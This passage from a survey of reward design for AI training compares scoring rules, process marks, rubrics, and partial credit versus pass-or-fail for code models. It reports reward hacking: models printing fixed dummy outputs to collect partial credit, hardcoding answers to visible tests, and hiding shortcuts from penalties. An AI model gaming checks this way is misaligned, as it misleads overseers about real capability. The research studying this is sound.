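Jagabathula and colleagues first construct a "tube", a region that moves over time, and any path that stays inside it satisfies the rule. The robot then needs to know only its position and the time, not its history. In one version, the reward at each moment is the radius of the tube minus the robot's distance from the tube's centre. If the radius is 1 metre, a robot 0.4 metres from the centre gets a reward of 0.6, and one 1.3 metres away gets −0.3. But the reward is highest at the centre, so training favours one path even though the rule may allow many.

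A designer may also want a score before the attempt is over. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses the range of values the final score could still take. Two seconds into the drive in the table, the robustness of the speed rule can't end above 2, however slowly the car goes from then on.

### Style learned from examples

It is hard to write a rule for a natural walk. In 2021 Xue Bin Peng and colleagues published a method called adversarial motion priors, which learns a style reward from recordings of movement. A second neural network, the discriminator, sees short transitions from one pose to the next. It learns to output 1 for transitions from the recordings and −1 for those of the simulated character in training. The character's style reward depends on the discriminator's output D:

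style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

A movement gets a reward of 1 if the discriminator classifies it as a recording (D = 1), 0.75 if D = 0, and 0 if D = −1. Training adds this reward to the task reward, with a weight for each, and the discriminator continues to train as the character improves.

Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues applied the method to a real four-legged robot in 2022, using a few seconds of recorded movement from a German Shepherd. The learned reward replaced a long list of hand-tuned penalties for awkward motion. But it measures only resemblance to the recordings, so if they contain no stairs, a sensible way of climbing stairs may earn a low style score.

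### Marking work step by step

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to mark each step of model-written solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a model to predict these marks. A solution's score is the product of the predicted probabilities that each step is correct. Four steps at 0.95 give 0.81, but if one step is 0.3 the score falls to 0.26. The product also penalises longer solutions, since 20 steps at 0.95 give 0.36.

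When Lightman and colleagues used these scores to choose among many solutions to each problem, they picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% when they used scores from a model trained only on final answers. Overman and Bayati cite the work as showing that supervising steps can outperform supervising outcomes alone. But its main comparison tested choosing among finished solutions, not training the model that writes them.

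An agent's steps are harder to mark because a sensible action may not be strictly correct or incorrect. *ClawTrack* uses a model judge to mark each turn on four qualities. These are alignment with the goal (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and checking of results (v). The score for a turn is

g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

and the process score is the average over all turns. A turn that is fully aligned with the goal, half efficient, makes full use of its information and checks nothing scores 0.6. With the same marks but an alignment of 0.3, it would score 0.18. In the lucky pass described earlier, the agent repeatedly got 0.3 for alignment, and no turn with that mark could score above 0.3.

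The judge follows written descriptions of what each mark means for the given task. Its marks agreed closely with averaged human marks (a correlation of 0.91), and four model judges agreed fairly well with one another (0.81 on average). The process score is an average over turns, so one disastrous turn in 20 lowers it by at most 0.05. Serious lapses therefore need separate treatment.

ClawTrack also used the process marks to select training examples. From about 20,000 recorded attempts by strong models, it selected 5,000 correct ones with the highest process scores. An 80-billion-parameter model trained on these scored 86 on the benchmark's pass@3 measure, compared with 67 when trained on 5,000 random correct attempts. Part of that gain may come from the measure itself, since a pass requires a process score of at least 0.60 as well as a task score of at least 0.75. But the average task score,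 which excludes the process marks, also rose from 0.55 to 0.64, so training on attempts with better conduct seems to have improved the model's results as well.

The qualities worth scoring differ between tasks. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* scores an agent's path through the work, its recovery from failures and its efficiency, with weights that depend on the task. If the assessors can't judge one quality, they leave it out and scale up the other weights. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the last quality is left out, the other two weights become 0.625 and 0.375. Leaving a quality out is reasonable if it doesn't apply, for example because nothing failed, but it could hide poor work if the record is incomplete.

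Every measure of this kind is therefore limited by what the record contains. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and warned that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. A log might contain every message and tool call but omit the permissions in force at the time. An assessor could then see that an agent issued a refund but not whether it was allowed to.

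### Combining manner with outcome

Suppose agent A achieves the whole outcome but ignores the procedure, so it scores 1 for outcome and 0 for procedure. Agent B scores 0.6 for outcome and 1 for procedure. Which agent ranks higher depends on how the designer combines the two scores.

| Rule | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.8 outcome and 0.2 procedure | 0.80 | 0.68 | A |
| Weighted sum, 0.6 outcome and 0.4 procedure | 0.60 | 0.76 | B |
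| Constraint on procedure, with a multiplier of 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Constraint on procedure, with a multiplier of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Outcome, with procedure as a gate | 0 | 0.60 | B |
| Priority order, procedure first | – | – | B |

A weighted sum fixes how much manner counts relative to outcome. With weights of 0.8 on outcome and 0.2 on procedure, ignoring the procedure completely lowers the score as much as losing a quarter of the outcome. B scores higher once the weight on procedure exceeds about 0.29. Sums suit qualities that people are willing to trade off, such as speed and politeness, and most rubrics use them. Grietzer's formula for honest action is also a sum, with an upper limit on each part.

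Choosing the weights is difficult. Halder and colleagues point out that suitable weights vary between driving situations, that people easily misinterpret them, and that they often require the designer to put different quantities on a common scale. A designer who gives procedure a weight of 0.2 may not realise that this permits the trade A makes.

With a constraint, the designer chooses a required level of conduct instead of a fixed weight for it. Training then maximises the outcome subject to that requirement, usually by subtracting a multiplier times the shortfall from the outcome score. In the table, the requirement is a procedure score of 1, so A loses the whole multiplier and B loses nothing. The training program raises the multiplier while the system falls short and lowers it when the system does better than required.

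*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to a small language model, aiming to make it as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of cost within limits. The experiment tracks c₀ + ξc₁, where c₀ is helpfulness, c₁ is cost and ξ is the weight on cost. This combined objective settles down during training, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the finished model was helpful and safe.

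Overman and Bayati adjust the multiplier while the system is in use. After each action they apply the rule

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. Here α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.5, a violation raises λ by 0.475 and a safe action lowers it by 0.025, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation. This keeps the long-run violation rate at or below about one in 20, provided that a cautious enough setting would eventually prevent harm. On a benchmark of text adventure games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the game reward, and violation rates closely matched the targets.

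A constraint on an average permits individual lapses. If the average procedure score must be at least 0.9, a system can behave like A in one case in ten and like B in the rest. This meets the requirement exactly and raises the average outcome from 0.60 to 0.64. For identity checks, a company would probably want a rule that applies to every customer.

A gate provides such a rule. ClawTrack multiplies its task score by a safety mark of 0 or 1, so an agent that deletes data without permission gets nothing for completing the task:

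task score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery from tool errors)

Cao and colleagues' six checks on customer-service agents worked the same way.

Gates have two drawbacks. If a model in training skips the identity check on every attempt, every attempt scores zero, and group-relative training has no score differences to use, just as when every attempt fails a hard task. Gates also magnify the checker's mistakes. If six gates each wrongly report a violation in 5% of sound attempts, independently of one another, about 26% of sound attempts will score zero. Gates therefore suit a few serious violations that a program can detect reliably.

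### Priority orders

When a system can't keep every rule, a gate would give all the available options zero, but a priority order can still be used to choose among them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes rulebooks, which were developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule scores how badly a course of action violates it, with 0 for full compliance. The rulebook ranks the rules, and a lower-ranked rule matters only if the higher ones don't settle the choice.

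Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the car is going too fast to stop. It can avoid a collision only by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. Censi and colleagues then change the case so that if the car crossed, it would collide with an oncoming vehicle and be at fault. If the rulebook ranks at-fault collisions as worse, the car hits the obstacle instead. Many people might dispute that ranking, but they can at least see it when the order is written down.

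A designer can score how badly a rule is broken, not only whether it is broken. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. A car that peaks at 48 km/h gets 3 if it spends one second above the limit and 30 if it spends ten. The basic robustness measure gives −3 in both cases.

A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked. In one example, a car can pass close to an obstacle or leave its lane to give the obstacle more room, and the rulebook doesn't determine which is better. This leaves developers some freedom, but they have to settle the order before the planning program can use the rulebook.

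Training also poses a problem because it needs a single number, and Halder and colleagues note that in general no single number can represent a strict priority order. If violations can take any value on a continuous scale, each level of the first violation needs its own interval of scores to rank the second, and the number line doesn't have room for that many non-overlapping intervals.

Rounding each violation to a limited number of levels makes it possible to combine strictly ranked rules into a single cost. With two rules and levels from 0 to 3, the cost could be four times the level of the more important violation plus the level of the other. A car with levels 1 and 3 then has a cost of 7, and one with levels 2 and 0 has a cost of 8, so the first is better, as the ranking requires. Without rounding, if speeding ranked above comfort, a car would score better by shortening a speeding violation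 by a millisecond, no matter how much discomfort that caused.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, records only whether the car broke each rule. A rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, so four ranked rules have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The score is the sum of the weights of the broken rules, so a car that breaks the top and bottom rules scores 9. The total respects the ranking, since breaking the top rule adds 8 and breaking the other three together adds only 7. However, a light bump and a fatal crash score the same unless they fall under separate rules.

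### Behaviour that no single-step reward can pick out

Even a designer who knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable may be unable to express it as a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward that depends only on the current state and action makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.

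Suppose, for example, that an agent writes two letters and may put either the day or the month first in dates, as long as it does the same in both. The reward for each letter depends only on that letter.

Putting the day first in both letters and putting the month first in both must each be a best policy. Changing only the second letter therefore can't raise the total in either case, so the day-first and month-first versions of that letter must earn the same amount. The same reasoning applies to the first letter. All four combinations then have equal totals, including the two inconsistent ones.

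A reward based on both letters easily solves the problem. So does adding the first letter's date format to the state, just as Meng and colleagues add a record of progress. The result therefore shows a limit of scoring each step in isolation and gives a reason to score manner from the whole transcript.

### Qualities left out of the score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a system whose score covers only some of the qualities people care about. If all the qualities draw on the same limited resources, and some further conditions hold, continued optimisation drives every omitted quality to its lowest possible value. This happens because the system takes resources away from the omitted qualities whenever that raises the score.

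Suppose a support agent has ten minutes for each customer and divides them between getting the refund right and explaining it. The score counts only the minutes spent on the refund. The value to the customer is the square root of the refund minutes plus the square root of the explanation minutes, so each extra minute on either helps less than the last.

| Minutes on refund | Minutes explaining | Score | Value to customer |
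|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first, service improves as the score rises. After the midpoint, the score keeps rising while the service gets worse, and at the maximum score the customer gets no explanation. Someone who checked the results early in training would have had good reason to approve of the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the outcome improves if the score covers all the qualities, or if people can revise the score as the system runs. Side-effect penalties are a partial substitute, because they discourage some kinds of damage that nobody listed. They would hardly help here, though, because a missing explanation doesn't change the customer's records.

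Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts can also hide them, as Google reports in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026).

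## Does partial credit train better models than pass or fail?

Programming problems allow a direct comparison, because one run of a program's tests gives both rewards. The pass-rate reward, which gives partial credit, is the fraction of tests passed. It should help most on problems where every attempt fails, since the model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward there. But DeepCoder's developers expected it to encourage shortcuts. Other groups have since compared the two rewards.

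### A trial that changed only the reward

In May 2026 Li and colleagues published a trial on three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 3,521 problems and tested it on 403 others. Each run lasted 768 steps, and at every step the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, or nearly 800,000 programs per run. Everything except the reward stayed the same.

They also trained one of the models with a second algorithm, RLOO ("reinforce leave-one-out"), which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Unlike the usual form of group-relative training, RLOO doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards.

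| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass-or-fail reward | Pass@1, pass-rate reward | Pass@16, pass-or-fail reward | Pass@16, pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, group-relative | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, group-relative | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, group-relative | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

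On single attempts, the two rewards produced nearly equal results in three of the four comparisons, and pass or fail led by 2.2 points in the fourth. Over 16 attempts, pass or fail led in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

These gaps are small. In the first comparison, the model trained on pass or fail could solve 15 test problems that the model trained on pass rates couldn't, and the reverse was true for 8. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five. Four results in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they all come from the same test problems. The trial is good evidence that the pass-rate reward didn't help much, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

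The pass-rate reward led early in group-relative training on the DeepSeek model, but the lead faded as training went on. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that group-relative training amplifies partial credit while full successes are scarce, because it divides by the spread of the rewards. A developer limited to a short run might still find the early lead useful.

By the end of training, the two versions of the DeepSeek model solved almost the same training problems. They agreed on 97%, with 2,650 solved by both and 774 by neither. The pass-rate version solved 45 problems that the other missed, and missed 52 that the other solved. If partial credit had helped it learn hard problems, it should have solved many more that the other couldn't.

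Two refinements made little difference. Giving harder tests more weight resulted in a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and then switching to pass or fail resulted in 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using pass or fail throughout.

### Why the extra signal didn't help

Programs often passed only some of their tests, so a lack of partial scores wasn't the explanation. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% had at least three different reward values, and 47.2% of the attempts in them earned a reward between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore examined the direction in which these rewards pushed the model.

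The researchers took a model from early in a pass-rate run and looked for problems on which all 16 of its attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, supplied a correct program for 392 of these problems. The researchers then made one small training update from the 16 failed attempts and measured whether the model had become more likely to write the correct program, which it had never trained on.

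The update barely changed the likelihood of the correct program. When the researchers added a reworded version of the correct program to the group, the update made the original clearly more likely under either reward. The pass-rate reward was therefore little better than no reward when every attempt failed, which is when it should have helped.

The researchers then repeated the measurement with one failed attempt at a time. In many groups, some attempts pushed the model towards the correct program and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled.

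In one of their examples, the task is to replace each entry in a grid with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid into an enormous number and then divided by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program took a more promising approach but passed fewer tests because it contained a logical error. The pass-rate reward gives the first program a higher score, even though it needs a different algorithm and the second needs only a repair.

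To find out how common this was, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to correct and a small change might fix it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different main algorithm, relied on rules of thumb fitted to the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

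They also found that in 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), training would reinforce a harmful program while discouraging a helpful one. This can happen even when the best program is helpful. Suppose two helpful programs score 0.9 and 0.2 and a harmful one scores 0.6. The mean is about 0.57, so training reinforces the harmful program and discourages the helpful one that scored 0.2.

The first figure is fairly robust, ranging from 28.8% to 37.4% across different judges and prompts. The second depends heavily on the judge, and fell to 23.0% when GPT-5.4 used the same prompt. DeepSeek-R1's figure also fell, to 41.9%, when the prompt no longer told the judge how many tests each program had passed. Conflicting updates therefore seem common, but it's less clear that they affect most problems.

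The diagnosis is also weak because the probe measures movement towards one particular correct program, and many problems have more than one. The probe could show no progress when an update made a different correct solution more likely, and the judge would count early attempts at that solution as harmful because their main algorithm was different.

### Nine easy tests and one hard one

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues at China Telecom (January 2026) propose a correction to the pass-rate reward, whose problem they trace to the mix of tests. They call a test easy if more than 80% of attempts pass it. On 53% of the problems in one large collection, over 90% of the tests were easy for an 8-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning. When most tests are easy, an attempt can beat its group's average just by avoiding slips on them, and passing a hard test adds very little.

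Their method, VeRPO, recalculates the weight of each test as the model trains:

weight = e^(−2ρ) ÷ N

Here ρ is the share of attempts that pass the test, and N is roughly the number of tests with a similar ρ. The first part gives harder tests more weight. Dividing by N makes a group of tests with similar ρ together count about as much as a single test.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem with nine easy tests and one hard test. Nine attempts pass each easy test, but only one passes the hard test. Attempt A passes all nine easy tests and fails the hard one, while attempt B passes the hard test but only four easy ones.

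An easy test has a difficulty weight of e^(−1.8), or about 0.165, and the hard test has e^(−0.2), or about 0.819. Dividing by N lowers the weight of each easy test to about 0.018 and leaves the hard test's weight unchanged.

| Scoring rule | A's score | B's score | A minus group mean | B minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.08 | −0.32 |
| Difficulty weights only | 1.49 | 1.48 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
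| Difficulty weights divided by N | 0.17 | 0.89 | −0.07 | +0.66 |

Rewarding the pass rate discourages B, the only attempt that passed the hard test. Difficulty weights alone leave A slightly ahead, because its nine small weights add up to more than B's one large weight. The full correction puts B far ahead.

This is an improvement only if passing the hard test shows progress. Suppose the correct output on that test is −1, meaning that no solution exists, and nine programs pass all the easy tests but overlook this case. The tenth ignores the input and always prints −1. The values of ρ are the same as before, so the first nine programs score 0.17 each and the useless tenth scores 0.82. A low ρ shows that a test is hard for this model, but a program can still pass that test without solving the problem.

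VeRPO also keeps a pass-or-fail reward, and for each attempt it adds the advantage from full success to the advantage from the weighted tests. When the model can make several attempts in a row, the reward for success shrinks by 5% with each attempt used. The pass-or-fail part keeps training aimed at complete solutions, but it can't correct the example above, because no program there passed every test.

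The team compared VeRPO with ordinary pass-or-fail training on six benchmarks, using an 8-billion-parameter model. VeRPO's average gain was 1.26 points when the model wrote one program per problem, and 3.12 points when it could make up to four attempts with test feedback after each. The largest gain, 8.83 points, was on competition problems from the site Codeforces.

The team's tests of separate parts show where that gain came from.

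| Reward, with up to four attempts | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass or fail | 31.61% | 30.50% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.41% | 29.64% |
| VeRPO's test weights alone | 37.62% | 31.14% |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.68% | 30.64% |
| VeRPO with plain pass rates as its partial credit | 35.75% | 32.00% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.44% | 33.07% |

About 3 of the 8.83 points remained when the team removed partial credit altogether, so they must come from other parts of the method. Partial credit accounts for the other 5.76 points, most of which depend on the corrected weights, since plain pass rates added only about 1 point on Codeforces.

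### Stopping at the first failure

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, used partial credit to train models that revise their own programs. Their reward is

(k ÷ T)²

where T is the number of tests and k is the number the program passes before its first failure. With ten tests, a program that first fails on the sixth earns 0.25, and one that first fails on the tenth earns 0.81.

Squaring the score doesn't change which of two programs scores higher, but it lowers the value of partial success. Suppose one approach always passes 60% of the tests, while another passes all of them 40% of the time and otherwise fails the first test. The first approach averages 0.6 and the second 0.4. Squaring lowers the first average to 0.36 and leaves the second at 0.4, so training favours the approach that sometimes solves the problem.

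The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with three rewards and tested it on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

| Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| Pass or fail | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| k ÷ T | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| (k ÷ T)² | 70.40% | 61.57% |

Partial credit added at least 4 points over pass or fail, and squaring added about 2 more. This is a much better result for partial credit than Li and colleagues found.

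Part of the explanation may be that pass or fail did unusually badly here, barely improving on the original model. Nearly half the training examples asked the model to revise an earlier program, and most of those programs were wrong. The model also made only eight attempts per example, half as many as in the trial by Li and colleagues. Both make it more likely that every attempt in a group fails.

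Stopping at the first failure also makes k ÷ T different from the pass rate. The program that always answers NO on the prime-number problem has a pass rate of 0.67. But if the tests come in random order, it passes only about 1.7 of them on average before it meets a prime, so k ÷ T averages about 0.11. The rule penalises this shortcut well, but it also makes a program's score depend on the order of the tests, so a nearly correct program that fails the first test scores 0.

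### When a dummy answer pays

The clearest case of partial credit going wrong is in *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write less common programming languages such as Lua and Fortran. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model learning Lua earned 1 for a program that passed every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without errors but printed the wrong output. Giving partial credit here seems reasonable, since a model that barely knows a language has to learn to write programs that run.

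The model learned to collect the 0.2. In the outputs the researchers inspected, it often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". On held-out Codeforces problems, two models trained this way solved 13.33% and 15.62%, compared with 24.76% for a model trained on pass or fail.

On LiveCodeBench, the partial-credit models solved 18.57% and 20.16% of problems, compared with 23.00% for the pass-or-fail model. This gap is weaker evidence, because two more pass-or-fail runs with the same group size and temperature (a setting for how much the model's output varies) scored 19.87% and 21.58%. All of these models did better than the original, which solved 11%.

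A short calculation shows when a dummy answer is worth more than an honest attempt. Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability p and crashes with probability c. Otherwise it runs but gives a wrong answer, which earns a partial reward b. Its average reward is

p + b(1 − p − c)

A program that prints a fixed string never crashes and, on most problems, never passes, so it always earns b. The dummy answer earns more on average when

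b > p + b(1 − p − c)

which simplifies to

p < bc ÷ (1 − b)

With b at 0.2, this becomes p < c/4, so the dummy answer scores higher on average than an honest attempt when honest attempts crash more than four times as often as they pass. The table gives the success rate below which this happens.

| Chance that an honest attempt crashes | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 10% |
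| 20% | 2.2% | 5% | 20% |
| 40% | 4.4% | 10% | 40% |

A dummy answer can earn more reward than an honest attempt only because it never crashes. A model that is new to a language crashes often and seldom passes, so the incentive to give up is strongest at the start of training. The incentive also varies between problems. On a problem that the model solves 11% of the time, honest attempts would have to crash more than 44% of the time for a dummy answer to earn more reward on average. On a problem that it solves 2% of the time, a crash rate just above 8% is enough.

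A designer can rearrange the inequality to find a safe partial reward b, which must be below p ÷ (p + c). If honest attempts pass 2% of the time and crash 20% of the time, b has to be under about 0.09. On problems where honest attempts never pass but sometimes crash, no positive value of b is safe, and these are the problems for which developers wanted partial credit.

The pass-rate reward can create the same incentive when a fixed answer is right on some tests. On the prime-number problem, always printing NO earns 0.67. If honest attempts pass every test 10% of the time, crash 30% of the time, and pass 80% of the tests the rest of the time, they average 0.58.

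Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the problem statement. The models wrote the answers to those tests directly into their programs, and the researchers went back to pass or fail.

### How far the programming trials conflict

The trials had largely similar results with the plain pass rate. Li and colleagues found no reliable benefit, and Wang and colleagues found that, used alone, it did worse than pass or fail on three of five benchmarks. Giving extra weight to hard tests wasn't enough either. Li and colleagues found no gain from it, and Wang and colleagues found that it also did worse than pass or fail on three of the five benchmarks.

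VeRPO's gains don't contradict these results, because Li and colleagues didn't test its two main ideas. They gave hard tests more weight but didn't correct for the number of similar tests. They used the pass rate first and pass or fail afterwards, but never both together. It is harder to explain why the early lead of the pass-rate reward faded in their trial, whereas VeRPO pulled ahead on Codeforces from about step 80 and kept its lead until training ended.

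Fu and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile, because even their unsquared reward clearly beat pass or fail. Either the weak pass-or-fail run or the rule of stopping at the first failure could explain this, but no trial has tested them separately.

The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than the choice of weights. Li and colleagues reached nearly the same final results with two algorithms. VeRPO normally doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. Adding that step lowered its Codeforces score from 40.44% to 38.05%, which is still well above the score from pass-or-fail rewards.

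Model size can't explain much of the disagreement either, because all these models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Chance might explain some of it. In *Agnostics*, the three pass-or-fail runs with the same main settings differed by about 3 points, so a gap of a point or two between single runs means little.

A trial in mathematics adds only weak evidence. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and tested it on 100 school-level problems. The model solved 40% after training mainly on whether the answer was correct and 28% after training on a graded score. But the graded score also rewarded features such as fluent text and the length of the reasoning, so the experiment tests the effect of rewarding those features more than the effect of partial credit.

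### Larger models and longer tasks

Software agents face a version of the easy-test problem that competition programs don't. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to resolve reported issues in real software projects. Most of a project's tests check existing behaviour and pass before the agent does anything, and only a few check the requested change.

Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and that 38 tests check existing behaviour and 2 check the change. An agent that changes nothing passes 38 of the 40 and earns 0.95. An agent that gets one new test to pass but breaks three old ones earns 0.90, so the reward favours doing nothing over this attempt.

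The researchers found this pattern in training. The average penalty for breaking existing behaviour was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, and 58.3% of the positive advantages went to patches (sets of code changes) that left the pass rate unchanged. The model trained on plain pass rates collapsed early, and its evaluation ended at step 50.

Their method, CodeLift, groups tests if the same patches pass them. It also merges patches that pass the same tests. It then weights each group of tests by the share of distinct patches that fail it, so tests that every patch passes have no weight. If the two agents in the example were the only ones, the three broken tests would count as one group with the same weight as the newly passing test, and both agents would score 0.25.

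CodeLift also scores the state of the code at points where the agent ran its own tests. If an agent makes progress and later spoils it, training can still reinforce the earlier steps.

The team compared several rewards on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which more often require changes to several files.

| Reward | Verified, pass@1 | Pro, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00% | 12.17% |
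| Pass or fail | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Balanced average (harmonic mean) of the pass rates on old and new tests | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| VeRPO-style weights | 34.45% | 19.50% |
| CodeLift's test groups only | 35.83% | 19.88% |
| Full CodeLift | 38.30% | 20.16% |

VeRPO-style weights made no difference on the easier benchmark and added 3 points on the harder one. CodeLift's test groups added 1.2 points on the easier benchmark and 3.3 on the harder one. Whether a well-designed form of partial credit looks useful may therefore depend on how hard the test problems are.

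These figures come from CodeLift's developers, who had to adapt VeRPO to a kind of task it wasn't designed for. CodeLift's advantage was smaller with a second model of similar size that was already better at programming. That model solved 34.59% of the Pro tasks before training. After pass or fail training, it solved 34.30% or 34.77%, depending on the algorithm, and after training with CodeLift, it solved 35.95% or 35.76%.

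In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), partial credit also improved a 14-billion-parameter agent for retail customer service in four of five runs, while pass or fail made it worse in four of five. Rounding the graded reward to 0, 0.5 or 1 kept 96% of its advantage over pass or fail, so most of the benefit came from giving failed attempts different scores, and finer grading added little. Concentrating the credit on particular turns of the conversation removed the gain. The comparison used a measure called assert-support instead of a plain success rate, so it doesn't show how many more tasks the agent completed.

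Developers of other long-task agents have made different choices. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that works through a computer's command line. Its developers began with pass or fail but found complete successes too rare to learn from, so they rewarded each check the agent passed. *FLARE* (2026) reports that adding a model judge's scores to a pass-or-fail reward improved results on all four software benchmarks tested, by 2.80 points on one. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards can be enough for long tasks.

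The best choice may change as a model improves. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs on long programming tasks by a model before the RL training. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. If the reward were the pass rate on those tests, that run would earn 0.86, and completing the work would add only 0.14. When a model can already do most of a task, pass-or-fail scoring puts far more of the reward on the part it still gets wrong, provided some attempts succeed.

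Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, keep the pass-or-fail reward and change where attempts begin. They calculate that the model learns most from this reward when about half its attempts succeed. Among 16 attempts, one success yields 15 pairs of a success and a failure to compare, while eight successes yield 64. Their method starts some new attempts from the opening steps of an earlier success when most attempts fail, and from the opening steps of a failure when most succeed. A dummy answer earns nothing under this scheme, but there is no successful opening to reuse on a task the model has never completed.

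## Can rubrics and model judges award graded credit reliably?

A program can earn partial credit for each test it passes, but a medical answer has no tests to count, so developers often score it with a rubric and a model judge. The score can be wrong because the judge credits something the answer doesn't contain, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Using a better judge can reduce the first kind of error, but the missing criteria still have to be added to the rubric.

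### From criteria to a number

Experts can write the criteria, but this takes so long that developers often use language models instead. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models about 40,000 medical and scientific questions with reference answers. The models wrote a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

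One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Four of the rubric's seven criteria show how the scoring works.

Suppose answer A calculates 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it, with no warning. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but doesn't show the formula.

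| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | No | Yes |
| Fails to mention the risks of correcting too quickly | −1 | Yes | No |

The judge gives a yes or no for each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine such verdicts as follows:

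score = (weights of good criteria met + sizes of penalties avoided) ÷ sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs

Answer A scores 5/15, or 0.33, and answer B scores (5 + 4 + 1)/15, or 0.67. Dividing by the total puts questions with different numbers of criteria on the same scale.

The medical benchmark HealthBench subtracts penalties instead, and divides by the positive weights alone. Answer A then scores (5 − 1)/14, or 0.29, and answer B scores 9/14, or 0.64. The two formulas differ most for answers that contain very little. If the penalty were for making a false statement, a blank answer would earn 1/15 under the first formula because it makes none, but 0 under HealthBench's.

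Under both rules, answer A gets about a third of the marks for advice that could harm the patient, because a weighted sum lets the correct formula make up for the wrong dose. A gate on the dose would prevent this.

### One overall mark

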